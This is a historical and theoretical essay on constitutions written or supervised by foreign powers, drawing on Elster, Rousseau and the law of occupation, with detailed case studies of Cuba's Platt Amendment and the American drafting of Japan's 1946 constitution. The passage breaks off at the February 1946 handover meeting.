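# Constitutions drafted or supervised by occupying and outside powers

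## Why a country might want, or fear, a constitution written by outsiders

A constitution creates a state's main offices, divides power among them and limits what they may do to citizens. Usually people from the country write it, but in some countries foreign officials wrote the text, set conditions for it, or brought the local parties to agree on it. American officials drafted most of Japan's constitution in little more than a week in 1946. Cuba's constitutional convention of 1901 had to accept an American right to intervene on the island. West German delegates wrote the Basic Law of 1949 under conditions set by the American, British and French commanders. Bosnia's constitution came out of peace talks at an American air base in 1995. Iraqis wrote their 2005 constitution to a timetable set under American occupation.

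People who write a constitution commonly expect to hold or compete for office under it, so they may write rules that favour themselves. The basic argument for letting a foreigner help is that someone who will go home afterwards has no such career to protect. But foreign governments have their own aims, and they do not have to live with the result.

### How framers favour themselves

In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), the political theorist Jon Elster sorted the motives of framers, the people who write a constitution, into interest, passion and reason. The interest can be the framer's own, that of a group such as a party or region, or that of an institution in which the framer sits. Elster thought purely personal interest was a fairly marginal factor, but he found a blatant case in the Czech constitution of 1992. Czechoslovakia was breaking up, and Czech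 members of the federal parliament had to vote to abolish their own jobs. The Czech framers, who sat in a single chamber, added a senate to the new constitution, and many observers took this as a promise of seats for those members. Once the federation was gone, the framers broke the promise, and three years later there had still been no senate election. The same framers gave themselves an immunity so broad that it covered traffic penalties.

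Group interest has more influence. Large parties tend to want single-member districts where the candidate with the most votes wins, and small parties want proportional representation. Neither admits this interest in public. Large parties talk about stable government and small ones about fair representation. Institutional interest also plays a part, since parliaments that write constitutions tend to make parliament strong, as in Poland in 1921 and France in 1946. After 1989, single-chamber assemblies in Hungary, Slovakia and Bulgaria wrote single-chamber constitutions, while two-chamber assemblies in Poland and Romania kept two chambers.

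Framers sometimes overreach. Elster (2015) recounts in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making* that the victorious allies needed the support of Napoleon's senators to restore the monarchy in 1814, and that the senators took the opportunity to draft a constitution giving themselves great powers and lavish economic privileges. The public was so indignant that Louis XVIII could disregard the senators' ambitions.

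Self-dealing is harder to undo in a constitution than in ordinary legislation, which a later majority can repeal. In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, Elster points out that a bare majority in an assembly can adopt a text that later generations can amend only with a much larger one. A party with a brief majority can therefore impose rules that still bind the country after that party has become a minority.

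One traditional defence of constitutions is that they protect people from decisions made in passion, much as Peter sober might chain up Peter drunk. Elster replied that countries mostly write constitutions in a crisis, so the framers may not be sober either. They also share the lasting prejudices of their society. In Bulgaria in 1990–91, ethnic Bulgarians controlled the drafting and adopted provisions hostile to the Turkish-speaking Muslim minority. Elster wrote in a footnote that framers can overcome such prejudices if they write under foreign supervision, or if a small enlightened minority at home does the writing. He gave the example of Romania, where strong pressure from the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, got illiberal provisions removed from the first draft.

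### Rousseau's stranger

The hope that an outsider might write better laws is much older. In *The Legislator*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that the ideal author of laws would observe every human passion but feel none, and would care about a people's happiness without depending on them for its own. No such being exists, so societies had to look for the nearest thing. Rousseau wrote that most Greek towns gave the job to foreigners, that many of the republics of modern Italy did the same, and that Geneva also did so and benefited.

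Rousseau attached two conditions, which matter more for the modern cases than the Greek example does. First, the person who writes the laws must not also rule the people, because the laws would then serve the lawgiver's passions and perpetuate the lawgiver's injustices. He cited Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, who gave up the throne before starting work, and Rome, which came close to ruin when it put lawmaking and sovereign power in the same hands. Second, the lawgiver may only draft the laws. A draft becomes law only through a free vote of the people, who cannot give up this right even if they wish to.

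Rousseau saw that this leaves the lawgiver with an enormous task and no authority to carry it out. The lawgiver cannot use force. Nor can he rely on argument, because people learn to value good institutions by living under them, and at the founding they have not yet done so. On Rousseau's account, this is why ancient founders tended to credit their laws to the gods.

An occupying power fails the condition about command because it governs the country while it shapes the law. This argument supports drafting by a foreigner who has been invited and has no troops. Cuba, Japan, West Germany and Iraq all had foreign armies on their soil while their constitutions were being drafted, so a defender of outside drafting needs another reason to trust the drafters.

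A country that distrusts its politicians can also look for remedies at home. In 1791 the French constituent assembly unanimously adopted Robespierre's motion to bar its own members from the first ordinary legislature. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, Benjamin Franklin proposed that senators draw no salary, so that nobody could accuse the delegates of creating paid posts for themselves; the motion lost by five votes to six. Elster recommends a specially elected assembly whose only task is to write the constitution. Some framers also act against their own interest. Elster reports that the German Social Democrats wrote votes for women into the constitution of 1919 knowing that it would hurt them at the polls. In Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel's movement gave up an electoral system under which it would have won the 1990 elections overwhelmingly, so that its Communist enemies could have seats.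 Local selfishness is therefore a tendency, and its strength has to be established for each country.

It is also not obvious that a good framer should have no interests. Elster at first contrasted reason, meaning impartial concern for the public good and for rights, with interest and passion, and wanted framers to be guided by reason as much as possible. Elster later softened this view, accepting that when the interests of Catholics and Protestants diverge, or those of French and English speakers, there may be no public interest above both. Bargaining is then a respectable way to write rules. *Reason, Interest, Rationality, and Passion in Constitution Drafting* (2008) goes further, criticizing most liberal theorists for accepting passion and bargaining only grudgingly. If a constitution is partly a treaty between groups, an impartial outsider can help them negotiate, but the groups must reach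 the agreement themselves.

### What outsiders want, and what they do not know

Foreign governments answer to their own voters, allies and generals. According to Tecimer's summary in *Scholarship in "Plain English"*, Noah Feldman, an American law professor who advised on Iraq's interim constitution, described three American groups that each tried to put their own aims into the country's new order. Human rights advocates wanted firm commitments to international treaties. Neoconservatives wanted a secular democracy on the Turkish model. The evangelical right wanted no official place for Islam, and its pressure led President George W. Bush to telephone the head of the occupation administration to urge a full guarantee of religious freedom. Whatever their merits, none of these aims arose from anything Iraqis had asked for. Feldman also thought that the most ambitious rights guarantees might weaken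 constitutional government by committing local rulers to promises they were unlikely to keep.

Outsiders also tend to know less about the country. Good intentions are of little use without sound beliefs about what effects rules will have, and Elster doubts that individual expertise is the best source of such beliefs. A representative assembly of middling ability may do better than a panel of experts because its members know from experience what problems people face. In the earlier essay, Elster also wanted to keep experts to a minimum because lawyers resist the deliberately vague wording that a political compromise may depend on. Both points are about experts in general, but they apply more strongly to foreigners.

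Rousseau counted the lawgiver's detachment as a virtue, but an exchange at the Philadelphia convention suggests it may also have a drawback. Elbridge Gerry wanted to make sure that new western states could never outnumber the Atlantic ones. Roger Sherman answered that the delegates were providing for their children and grandchildren, who might just as well end up living in the west. He was appealing to the delegates' self-interest to argue for fair treatment of people who were not in the room. Foreign officials are not tempted to write themselves into office, but they also lack this reason to be prudent, because they and their families will not have to live under the rules they write.

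### Drafting, supervising, brokering, advising

How much any of this matters depends on what the outsiders do. An outside drafter is a foreign official or government that writes constitutional text for another country, as the Americans did in Japan. An outside supervisor lets local people write the text but sets conditions, comments on drafts or must approve the result, as the Allies did in West Germany. A broker brings rival local parties to a settlement. An adviser offers expertise that the framers may ignore. These roles overlap, and *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2008) treats foreign influence as a matter of degree. It mentions Sudan, where foreign governments worked hard on the peace deal that came before the constitution but had little direct part in the constitution itself.

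Elster's distinction between upstream and downstream constraints is useful for describing outside supervision. Upstream constraints are instructions that an assembly receives before it starts to deliberate. Downstream constraints come from the need to get somebody's approval at the end, which framers anticipate while they write. The western Allies used both kinds in Germany. But constraints only bind framers who can't safely ignore them, and assemblies have often defied the authority that created them. We can therefore infer rather little from an outside supervisor's formal powers about who won a given argument.

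Occupation also differs from colonial rule. Elkins and colleagues use the term "occupation" only where the state was independent before the foreign power arrived, because otherwise one cannot ask whether the occupier diverted the country from its own path. They define an occupation constitution as one adopted during an occupation or within three years of its end. They exclude colonial constitutions, though many of these also followed foreign models. Ghana and Nigeria, for example, adopted British parliamentary forms, and Ivory Coast followed the French model. Elkins and colleagues also exclude occupations of only part of a country, such as that of northern Cyprus, and United Nations administrations, such as those in Cambodia and East Timor.

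This distinction is not always clear. Cuba passed directly from Spanish to American control, so it had no earlier independence to lose, yet Elkins and colleagues themselves use it as an example of what goes wrong with occupation constitutions. Burra (2026) argues in *The adoption of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* that the modern rules on occupation, despite their advances, kept exclusions rooted in colonial ideas of who could be sovereign.

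### What the law lets an occupier change

International law starts from the position that an occupier is a temporary caretaker. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an occupier gains no sovereignty and must respect existing laws and institutions as far as possible. The drafters of the Hague Regulations of 1907 thought of occupation as an interval between states at war. An ICRC report describes the regulations as designed mainly to preserve the occupied state's interests and institutions until that interval ended.

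Article 43 of those regulations, the central provision, requires an occupier to do what it can to restore public order and civil life, "while respecting, unless absolutely prevented, the laws in force in the country". The international lawyer Marco Sassòli (2005), in *Legislation and Maintenance of Public Order and Civil Life by Occupying Powers*, takes "laws" to include the constitution, so whether an occupier may change it depends largely on the meaning of "absolutely prevented". Article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 partly clarifies that phrase. Existing criminal law stays in force unless it threatens the occupier's security or obstructs the Convention. The occupier may also issue rules that are essential for its duties under the Convention, for orderly government and for its own security. Lawyers dispute whether this power to issue rules extends beyond criminal law. Sassòli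 thinks it does, partly because the drafters in 1949 voted 20 to 8 for wording that omitted "penal".

Even on that generous reading, an occupier has little room to remake a constitution. It may not turn a republic into an absolute monarchy or a liberal economy into a communist one. It may abolish a political system that poses a continuing threat to its troops, and some lawyers have justified the removal of Nazi institutions from Germany on this ground. Sassòli would also let it abolish laws that violate human rights, provided that it changes no more than it must and stays close to local traditions. For instance, an American or British occupier could fix an unfair continental trial system but could not replace it with its own system. Sassòli judged by these tests that the occupiers of Iraq broke the law when they allowed full foreign ownership of Iraqi companies, because the Iraqi constitution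 had reserved ownership for citizens of Arab countries.

These limits are weaker in practice than they sound, because the occupier decides what is necessary and normally nobody can review that decision while the occupation lasts. *Preoccupied with occupation*, a history of these rules, finds that many occupiers and scholars worked to justify exceptions to the general ban.

Germany and Japan did not fit this scheme at all. Lawyers explained their treatment by *debellatio*, the doctrine that a totally defeated enemy state ceases to be a party to the war, and the law protecting an occupied country no longer applies. An American tribunal at Nuremberg adopted this view of Germany when it tried Nazi judges and officials. In its judgment, reproduced by the Mazal Library, the tribunal quoted with approval the argument that the Hague Regulations covered only what the Allies did before the German government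 was gone. It also quoted a passage saying that the defeat had "drastically changed" the legal character of the occupation. The doctrine suits Germany, where no central government remained, better than Japan, where the emperor and the cabinet stayed in place despite an unconditional surrender.

Sassòli denies that either country is a precedent. Both had exceptionally odious regimes, and the Geneva Convention of 1949 now applies after the fighting ends, so total defeat no longer lifts the limits on an occupier. The Americans who wrote Japan's draft in 1946 therefore had more freedom than their successors in Iraq. Political attitudes had also become less permissive toward occupiers. Feldman, in Tecimer's summary, distinguishes the old practice of writing a constitution for a defeated enemy from a newer kind of imposition, which takes place amid wide agreement that people should govern themselves.

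### Why a constitution lasts without a guarantor

Elkins and colleagues examine whether a constitution written by an occupier will hold, which is a separate question from whether the occupier may write one. They use a theory drawn mainly from the political scientists Russell Hardin and Barry Weingast.

A constitution is an agreement among the powerful groups in a society, but unlike a commercial contract, it has no court above it that can force all the parties to obey. It lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that every group able to wreck it is better off keeping it. The groups need not gain equally, but any that lose under the rules must expect to lose more by fighting for new ones.

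The condition is easy to put in symbols. Let *B* be what a group gets inside the bargain, *W* what it would get by breaking the rules and winning, *L* what it would be left with if it tried and failed, and *p* its chance of success. The group keeps to the constitution as long as

*B* ≥ *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*.

With invented values of 50 for *B*, 100 for *W* and 0 for *L*, the group stays loyal if its chance of success is one half or less.

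In a democracy, *p* ultimately stays low because citizens, or at least a broad group of elites, are ready to resist a breach. If a president stays on after the term ends and most people refuse to cooperate, the attempt fails. But anyone who resists alone risks prison or worse and changes nothing, so each person waits to see what others will do. People may also disagree about whether the president has done anything wrong. Everyone will therefore probably put up with it, and a president who foresees this has little reason to leave.

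A written text can break the deadlock. If everyone knows that the constitution sets the president's term at four years, staying into a fifth is a clear signal of a breach. Each citizen can see it and expect others to see it and act. Game theorists call such a signal a focal point. If the president expects strong enough resistance, he leaves on time without anyone having to resist.

For the text to work this way, citizens must know it well and respect it. Elkins and colleagues expect foreign authorship to reduce both knowledge and respect. Occupiers and a few local leaders tend to draft in secret, so the public learns little about the rules. The rules are also less likely to match people's existing beliefs about the limits of government, and after a lost war, national pride makes people resist anything visibly imported. The Philadelphia convention also met in secret, yet Americans came to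 know the constitution it wrote well enough, so foreign origin looks like a more serious handicap than secrecy.

Foreign enforcement does another kind of harm. While an occupier punishes breaches of the constitution, citizens have no reason to organise against them and may lose the habit of watching their rulers. In the numerical example, foreign troops might hold a group's chance of successfully breaking the rules at one in ten. The group behaves well, and everyone can mistake this for loyalty to the constitution. When the troops leave, the chance may rise to seven in ten, and the group now gains by breaking the rules, though its preferences have not changed. A guarantor that remains ready to intervene also creates trouble. In Cuba, rival factions stopped compromising and tried to draw the United States in on their side.

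Under the theory, a constitution written by outsiders can still succeed, because authorship matters only through its effects on what people know, respect and expect to gain. Tecimer reports a similar view from Feldman, that constitutional rules take root when local elites find that the rules serve them. An outsider who wrote such rules, by insight or luck, could leave behind a constitution that lasts.

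### Four questions for five countries

Judging whether outsiders in Cuba, Japan, West Germany, Bosnia and Iraq escaped the self-interest of local politicians requires answering four questions. The first is what the local drafters wanted for themselves, since outside pressure could correct a draft that would have entrenched their power. The second is what the outsiders wanted, since their own security, financial interests and voters at home may explain a clause just as well as concern for the people who would live under it. The third is who could enforce or change the text, since a right of intervention, a foreign veto or a very high bar to amendment can keep a rule in force after it has lost local support. The fourth is what happened once the outsiders withdrew or loosened their hold, and local groups could break the rules without a foreign power to stop them.

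## Cuba 1901: an occupier writes its own rights into the constitution

Elected Cubans wrote almost all of the constitution under which Cuba became independent. The United States, whose army held the island, then refused to leave until the Cubans added a short appendix giving Washington land for naval bases and a right to intervene. Because different people wrote the two parts, readers can see fairly easily what each side wanted.

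In April 1898, when the US Congress resolved to enter Cuba's war of independence against Spain, it declared the Cubans free and promised to leave the government of the island to them. López Rivero and Ibarra's *Sobre transigentes e intransigentes en la Cuba ocupada, 1898-1902* traces how Washington qualified this promise. In the peace treaty with Spain that December, the United States limited its own obligations in Cuba to the period of occupation, but agreed to advise any later Cuban government to accept the same obligations. In July 1900 the military government called a constitutional convention. It ordered the delegates to write a constitution and, as part of it, to agree with the American government on relations between the two countries.

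The convention of 31 delegates opened in Havana that November. It defied American wishes most clearly on suffrage. The occupation authorities had restricted the vote for the convention itself with literacy and property tests, exempting veterans of the Cuban Liberation Army. López Rivero and Ibarra count 131,627 voters in a population of 1,572,796, or about 8 per cent. General Leonard Wood, the military governor, and Elihu Root, the secretary of war, wanted similar limits to continue after independence, but the convention gave the vote to all adult Cuban men. This suited delegates who had made their names in the independence movement and could expect to do well with a wide electorate.

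The delegates also left relations with the United States out of the constitution, because they thought only a future Cuban government could settle them. On 26 February 1901 they approved a set of proposals for that government. Cuba would sign no agreement that compromised its independence, and would let no foreign power gain authority over its territory through colonisation or for military purposes. Nobody could use the island as a base for war against the United States or any other country. Cuba would also take over American obligations under the peace treaty, recognise the military government's acts of good administration, and negotiate a trade treaty.

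By then the delegates already knew what Washington wanted. Root had drafted a list of terms, and Senator Orville Platt had attached it to an army spending bill, according to ConnecticutHistory.org's *The Platt Amendment*. The Senate passed it by 43 to 20 the day after the Cuban vote. The House followed by 161 to 136, and President William McKinley signed it on 2 March. Congress said the amendment fulfilled its promise of 1898. The preamble authorised the president to leave Cuba to its people as soon as they had a government under a constitution that included the American terms (reproduced in Spanish in Movimiento C40's *Enmienda Platt de 1901*, 2022).

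### Whom the clauses served

The treaty clause barred Cuba from making any agreement with a foreign power that would impair its independence, and from giving a foreign power control over any part of the island. This served both countries, since Washington feared that European governments, especially Germany's, would gain a foothold in the Caribbean, and the Cubans had just volunteered almost the same commitment.

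The clause on public debt barred Cuba from borrowing more than it could repay from its ordinary revenues after meeting current expenses. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, the Americans worried that European powers would send warships to collect on defaulted loans. Of all the terms, this one comes closest to the general argument for outside drafting, since it could protect future taxpayers from politicians who wanted to spend now and leave others the debt. But it also gave Washington grounds to complain about Cuban budgets.

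The clause that caused most of the trouble gave the United States a right to intervene "for the preservation of Cuban independence" (quoted by the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center) and to maintain a government adequate to protect life, property and individual liberty. The text did not specify who should judge whether a government was adequate, so in practice the Americans would decide. Property owners, many of them American, stood to gain from this.

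In *Could and Should America Have Made an Ottoman Republic in 1919?*, the American law professor Paul Carrington compares the clause to the part of the US Constitution that guarantees each state a republican form of government. He does not develop the comparison, which is limited because American states elect members of the Congress that might act against them, while Cuba had no vote in Washington.

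The naval clause required Cuba to sell or lease land for coaling or naval stations. The text reprinted in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The Platt Amendment* gives three purposes for this, which are to help the United States maintain Cuban independence, to protect the Cuban people, and to provide for American defence. By including the third, the drafters openly acknowledged that the clause served their own country.

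One of the remaining terms committed Cuba to maintaining sanitation in its cities. Wood's administration had rid Havana of yellow fever by killing the mosquitoes that carried it, and both Cubans and people in the American ports that traded with them had reason to want the disease kept away. Other clauses protected acts of the occupation government and left the ownership of the Isle of Pines, off Cuba's southern coast, to a later treaty.

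The last clause required Cuba to repeat the other provisions in a permanent treaty, which the two governments signed in May 1903. Even if Cubans later amended their constitution, they could not lawfully cancel the treaty without American consent.

In their February proposals, the Cubans had already offered to keep foreign powers out and to deny everyone a base for attacking the United States, so these terms reflected shared interests. The Cubans had not offered a right of intervention, naval stations or a limit on debt, which reflected American interests. An American strategist could argue that a new republic without a navy could not keep its promises against Germany. That seems a reasonable argument for naval stations, but it is much less persuasive as an argument for a right to judge how Cuba governed itself.

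### The convention gives way

López Rivero and Ibarra trace the delegates' positions through ten recorded votes on relations with the United States. On 1 April 1901 Salvador Cisneros Betancourt moved that the convention refuse even to discuss the matter. Five other delegates proposed sending a commission to Washington for a clear statement from the president, complaining that the island's whole political problem had been left to the convention alone. Later that month six delegates asked the convention to declare its opposition, singling out the clauses on intervention, the Isle of Pines and naval stations. In May Juan Gualberto Gómez and Manuel Ramón Silva argued for outright rejection, saying the convention had no authority to reduce the independence of a state that did not yet exist.

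On 28 May the convention voted 15 to 14 to accept the amendment with modifications. The US government rejected the modified version. On 12 June the convention accepted the original text by 16 to 11; one opponent had changed sides and two others did not vote.

Eliseo Giberga, who had drafted a conditional acceptance in April, called it an unavoidable necessity. According to the blog *unique information of united states 21* (2012), the American government also promised a trade treaty that would guarantee Cuban sugar access to its market. The Cubans had asked for one in February, so the promise was probably some inducement to accept.

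All the delegates had opposed the amendment in February, so López Rivero and Ibarra think it is a mistake to sort them into its friends and enemies. They used eight of the ten votes to rank 29 delegates by how far each went along with the steps toward acceptance, and divided them into 15 who were willing to compromise and 14 who were not. Only one delegate, Emilio Núñez, supported acceptance at every step, while six resisted throughout. On this reading, the two groups wanted much the same thing but disagreed about what was possible while a foreign army was in the country.

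This seems right to me as a description of the choice, except that it leaves the quality of the consent open.

Refusal would have prolonged military rule, with no end date, rather than given Cuba the constitution its delegates had written. The vote of 12 June therefore shows that a majority preferred a restricted republic to continued occupation, but it is weak evidence of whether they thought the terms fair.

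### How a right to intervene invited disorder

William Jennings Bryan and other American critics of empire warned that the intervention clause would damage Cuban politics. Carrington, drawing on Whitney Perkins's 1981 study *Constraint of Empire*, concludes that they were right and that the clause "begot the disorders that it had been intended to prevent".

A party that loses an election, even a rigged one, normally has to weigh the losses a revolt would bring against its chance of winning. Under the Platt Amendment, a revolt only had to cause enough disorder to bring in the Americans, who might then hold a new election. In terms of the theory of self-enforcing constitutions, the clause raised what a group could expect from a failed rebellion. The party in power was also tempted to refuse to bargain with its rivals and hope that American troops would put them down.

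Both temptations were at work in 1906. Tomás Estrada Palma, Cuba's first president, had secured a second term in an election that his party rigged, according to the manuscript dealer Seth Kaller. The defeated Liberals, whose candidate was José Miguel Gómez, rebelled in August 1906. On 1 September the American chargé d'affaires in Havana reported that an amnesty offer had failed and that the president strongly opposed any compromise (*Telegram from Jacob Sleeper to William Loeb*, 1906). A week later Estrada Palma asked for two American warships and said he would request intervention afterwards. He wanted the request for ships kept secret, according to *Telegram from Frank Maximilian Steinhart to William Loeb* (1906).

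On 13 September Estrada Palma told Sleeper that his troops could beat the rebels in the countryside but he could not guarantee the safety of Americans in Havana. He welcomed the idea of a landing, and sailors came ashore from the USS *Denver*. Washington had cabled instructions against this, and the sailors soon went back to their ship. Sleeper reported in *Chargé Sleeper to the Secretary of State* that Estrada Palma expressed great regret and said he would ask President Theodore Roosevelt to let them stay.

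The next day Estrada Palma told the Cuban Congress that his government had only 3,000 rural guards, scattered across the island. He said he had spent the country's money on schools and public works and had never thought of preparing for war. An American guarantee would make such a choice less risky, though he did not give that as his reason.

Roosevelt sent William Howard Taft, Root's successor as secretary of war, to seek a settlement. The rebels wanted a new election, and The Spectator (1906) reported that President Estrada Palma was unwilling to grant one. According to an account preserved by the Oficina del Historiador de La Habana, Taft told him that patriotism sometimes demands a sacrifice, and Estrada Palma answered that he would not take lessons in patriotism from Taft. On 28 September Estrada Palma, his vice-president and his cabinet resigned. The Cuban Congress could not gather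 a quorum, so the country had no government, and Taft took over as provisional governor the next day.

These documents are strong evidence that the government asked for foreign help while refusing to compromise. The evidence about the rebels' motives is weaker. Carrington writes that they wanted the Americans back to run an honest election, and the Waikato Times' *The Cuban Revolt* (1906) reported that both sides wanted intervention. The rebels did benefit from the intervention. The Americans governed until January 1909 and held new elections, which Gómez won.

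Roosevelt had little wish to intervene and announced that he would not take sides. But in Office of the Historian's *The President to Acting Secretary of State Bacon* (1906), he also wrote of "fulfilling American obligations to Cuba". He was now treating the right the amendment had given the United States as a duty, and Cuban politicians could still trigger that duty, despite his reluctance, by making the country ungovernable.

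American forces returned in 1912 and 1917. In 1917 the Liberals had again risen after a disputed election, but this time Washington backed the government. The 1912 landing is weaker evidence that the clause made compromise harder, because that revolt began with a ban on a party organised by Black Cubans, not a contest between the main parties. Cuba might also have had revolts without the amendment, as other young republics in the region did. The argument is still good, but nobody can say how much of the disorder the clause caused.

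### The American defence, and what survived

The National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)* describes the agreement as an attempt to protect Cuba's independence from foreign intervention. Root, by then secretary of state, similarly insisted during the crisis of 1906 that the United States was acting to preserve Cuban independence, and he called the crisis a hard lesson in self-government (Office of the Historian, *The Secretary of State to the Cuban Minister*, 1906). He was addressing Gonzalo de Quesada, the Cuban minister in Washington, who as a delegate in 1901 had helped write the report recommending acceptance with modifications.

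Part of this defence is right. No European power took control of Cuba, and the Americans twice handed the island back, in 1902 and 1909, although Wood had favoured annexing it. The amendment is harder to credit with keeping Europeans out, since the Cubans had offered to exclude them anyway and the United States was strong enough to resist them without it. The amendment failed as a means of keeping order little more than four years after independence. It did more for American business. The publisher's summary of a history by Louis Pérez calls the amendment's concessions the principal instrument of American expansion in Cuba, through which the United States gained control over resources and markets.

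Cubans continued to oppose the amendment. Ramón Grau San Martín, who became president after a revolution in 1933, made hostility to the amendment and to intervention a main theme of his short government, according to Cuba Memorias. In 1934 Cuba and the United States replaced the 1903 treaty with one that ended the right to intervene. Cuba adopted a new constitution in 1940.

The naval clause lasted longer. Cuba leased land at Guantánamo Bay to the United States in 1903, and the treaty of 1934 kept the lease in force until both governments agreed to change it or the Americans left. The base is still there, although Cuban governments since the revolution of 1959 have wanted the land back.

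## Japan 1946: how the American draft was written, negotiated and adopted

The Americans wrote the first full draft of Japan's constitution, whereas in Cuba they had attached a short appendix to a constitution that Cubans had written. Japanese officials and legislators then amended the draft under American supervision.

Japan surrendered in August 1945 after accepting the Potsdam Declaration, in which the Allies demanded disarmament and democratic reform. According to *Popular Sovereignty and the Emperor System*, by Japan's National Diet Library, the government accepted on the understanding that the emperor would keep his powers as sovereign. The Allies answered that he would be subject to their Supreme Commander and that the Japanese people would freely choose their form of government.

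### What Matsumoto wanted to keep

The constitution then in force dated from 1889, in the reign of the Meiji emperor. It called the emperor "sacred and inviolable" and gave him all the rights of sovereignty (*The Constitution of the Empire of Japan, 1889*, translation published by Project Gutenberg). In practice, advisers and ministers governed in his name and did not answer to the Diet, the Japanese parliament, according to *Six Days to Reinvent Japan* (Gibney 1996), an account based partly on interviews with the American drafters.

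In October 1945 General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander, told Prime Minister Kijuro Shidehara that the constitution needed full reform. The cabinet set up a committee under Joji Matsumoto, a minister and professor of commercial law. Elkins and colleagues note his close ties to the *zaibatsu*, the conglomerates that had dominated the pre-war economy. The committee believed that militarists had abused a basically sound constitution, so it proposed modest changes.

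Matsumoto sent a summary of his proposals to MacArthur's headquarters (GHQ) on 8 February 1946. The National Diet Library's *Comments on the Document "Gist of the Revision of the Constitution"* (1946) reproduces it with an American critique. Matsumoto described the emperor as "supreme" instead of "sacred" but left his legislative power unchanged. The emperor could still dissolve the lower house and veto constitutional amendments. The Privy Council, a group of advisers responsible only to the emperor, would survive. The upper house would become a House of Senators, with some members appointed by the emperor. To overrule it, the elected house would have to pass a bill three times in a row, each time by two-thirds of all its members.

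Some of Matsumoto's proposals weakened the old system. Ministers would answer to the Diet even for the command of the armed forces, and the emperor would normally need its consent to go to war. But American critics pointed out that laws could still restrict every right, that foreigners had no protection, and that residents would not elect their local officials.

This is close to what Elster's account of institutional interest would predict. Ministers and court advisers had much to lose from popular sovereignty, and a minister was in charge of the revision. Self-interest is probably not the whole explanation, since many conservatives sincerely revered the throne. The Liberal and Progressive parties, which had to compete for votes, also proposed only small changes.

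### Why MacArthur hurried

On 1 February the newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* published a leaked draft from the committee and attacked it as too conservative. The draft, which the Constitutional Investigation Committee (1946) had marked as provisional, began by declaring Japan a monarchy in which the emperor exercised sovereignty as before. According to the National Diet Library's *Constitution Reform (The MATSUMOTO Committee)*, this was the more liberal of the committee's two versions. Matsumoto submitted the more conservative one a week later.

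Brigadier General Courtney Whitney ran Government Section, the GHQ office that dealt with constitutional reform. In a memorandum that Nishi quotes in *松本憲法草案のスクープ*, a Japanese account of the leak, Whitney told MacArthur that a "reactionary group" controlled the revision and was far from a text MacArthur could accept. Whitney thought it better to steer the group before it formally committed itself to a draft than to make it start again afterwards.

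The Americans also faced a deadline, because the Far Eastern Commission would begin work on 26 February. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had agreed in December 1945 to create the Commission, a body of Allied governments with authority over constitutional change in Japan. According to the National Diet Library's *Formulation of the GHQ Draft and Response of the Japanese Government*, Whitney advised MacArthur that nothing restricted his power over the constitution until the Commission had decided its policy.

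MacArthur feared the Commission partly because some of the Allies wanted to try Emperor Hirohito as a war criminal. Many Americans also wanted to abolish the throne, but MacArthur had decided to keep the emperor because this would make the occupation easier to run. Gibney reports that MacArthur feared blood would flow in the streets if the Allies deposed Hirohito. If Japan quickly adopted a constitution that left the emperor without power, there would be less reason to remove him. MacArthur's interest was therefore much the same as that of Japanese conservatives on the issue they cared about most.

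On 3 February MacArthur gave Whitney a page of instructions, which the National Diet Library publishes as *Three basic points stated by Supreme Commander to be "musts"*. The emperor would remain at the head of the state, but use his powers under the constitution and in response to the people's will. Japan would give up war, even in self-defence, and have no armed forces. The feudal system would end, and no peerage outside the imperial family would outlast its present holders. In the last line, MacArthur asked for a budget modelled on the British system. Colonel Charles Kades, who led the drafting, told Gibney that he didn't think any of the drafters knew what that system was.

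### The drafters and their sources

Whitney assembled about 25 Americans on 4 February and ordered them to work in absolute secrecy, according to the National Diet Library's *GHQ Original Draft*. Kades, a lawyer who had served in Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal administration, told Gibney that he had arrived knowing nothing about Japan beyond what he had read in his local newspaper. His colleagues included four other lawyers, a doctor, a novelist and a former governor of Puerto Rico. Milton Esman, then a 24-year-old with a new doctorate, recalled that the group thought it could reproduce American experience almost totally in Japan.

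Beate Sirota, who was 22, knew Japan because she had grown up there. She drove around the ruins of Tokyo in a jeep collecting foreign constitutions from libraries, taking only a few from each so that the librarians would not guess what she was doing.

The American drafters were the poorly informed foreigners that critics of outside drafting worry about, but they had read some Japanese proposals. The most useful was an outline published on 26 December 1945 by the Constitution Investigation Association, a private group. The National Diet Library's *Part 2 Creation of Various Proposals to Reform the Constitution* lists its main points: the people would be sovereign, the emperor would perform only national ceremonies, men and women would be equal, and everyone would have a "right to life", meaning a decent minimum standard of living. According to the library's *Documents with Commentaries*, a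 member who spoke fluent English took the outline to GHQ.

Lieutenant Colonel Milo Rowell, a lawyer in Government Section, reviewed the outline in January. In a memorandum that the National Diet Library reproduces as *Comments on Constitutional Revision proposed by Private Group*, he noted that the outline gave no rights to people accused of crimes. Japanese police had held suspects for months or years without charge while trying to force confessions. Rowell strongly recommended constitutional guarantees against this, and the American draft contained ten articles on arrest, searches, torture and trials, including one that banned convictions based on a confession alone.

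The emperor's role in the American draft resembles the one in the Association's outline, which GHQ staff had studied closely. It is hard to say how much they took from it, because an American policy paper of January 1946 also recommended that the emperor act only on the cabinet's advice. But the draft's central ideas had Japanese supporters before the Americans started writing.

MacArthur received the text on the evening of 10 February. The National Diet Library's *GHQ Draft, February 13, 1946* (2003) mentions one change he ordered, the removal of a provision that barred future amendments from limiting or cancelling the rights in the constitution. The drafters had quarrelled over this provision. Without it, later generations could amend any part of the text if two-thirds of the Diet and a majority of voters agreed. Government Section finished the draft on 12 February.

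### The handover

The next morning, Whitney took the draft to the residence of the foreign minister, Shigeru Yoshida. Yoshida and Matsumoto had apparently expected to discuss Matsumoto's proposals, since their papers covered the table. Kades, Rowell and a third drafter, Commander Alfred Hussey, wrote an account of the meeting, which the National Diet Library publishes as *Record of Events on 13 February 1946* (1946). The account is one-sided but frank, since it records the Americans' own threats.

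Whitney told the ministers that their draft was wholly unacceptable, gave them copies of the American one and went out into the garden while they read it. When Yoshida's assistant joined him there, Whitney remarked, six months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, that the Americans were "enjoying the warmth of atomic energy".

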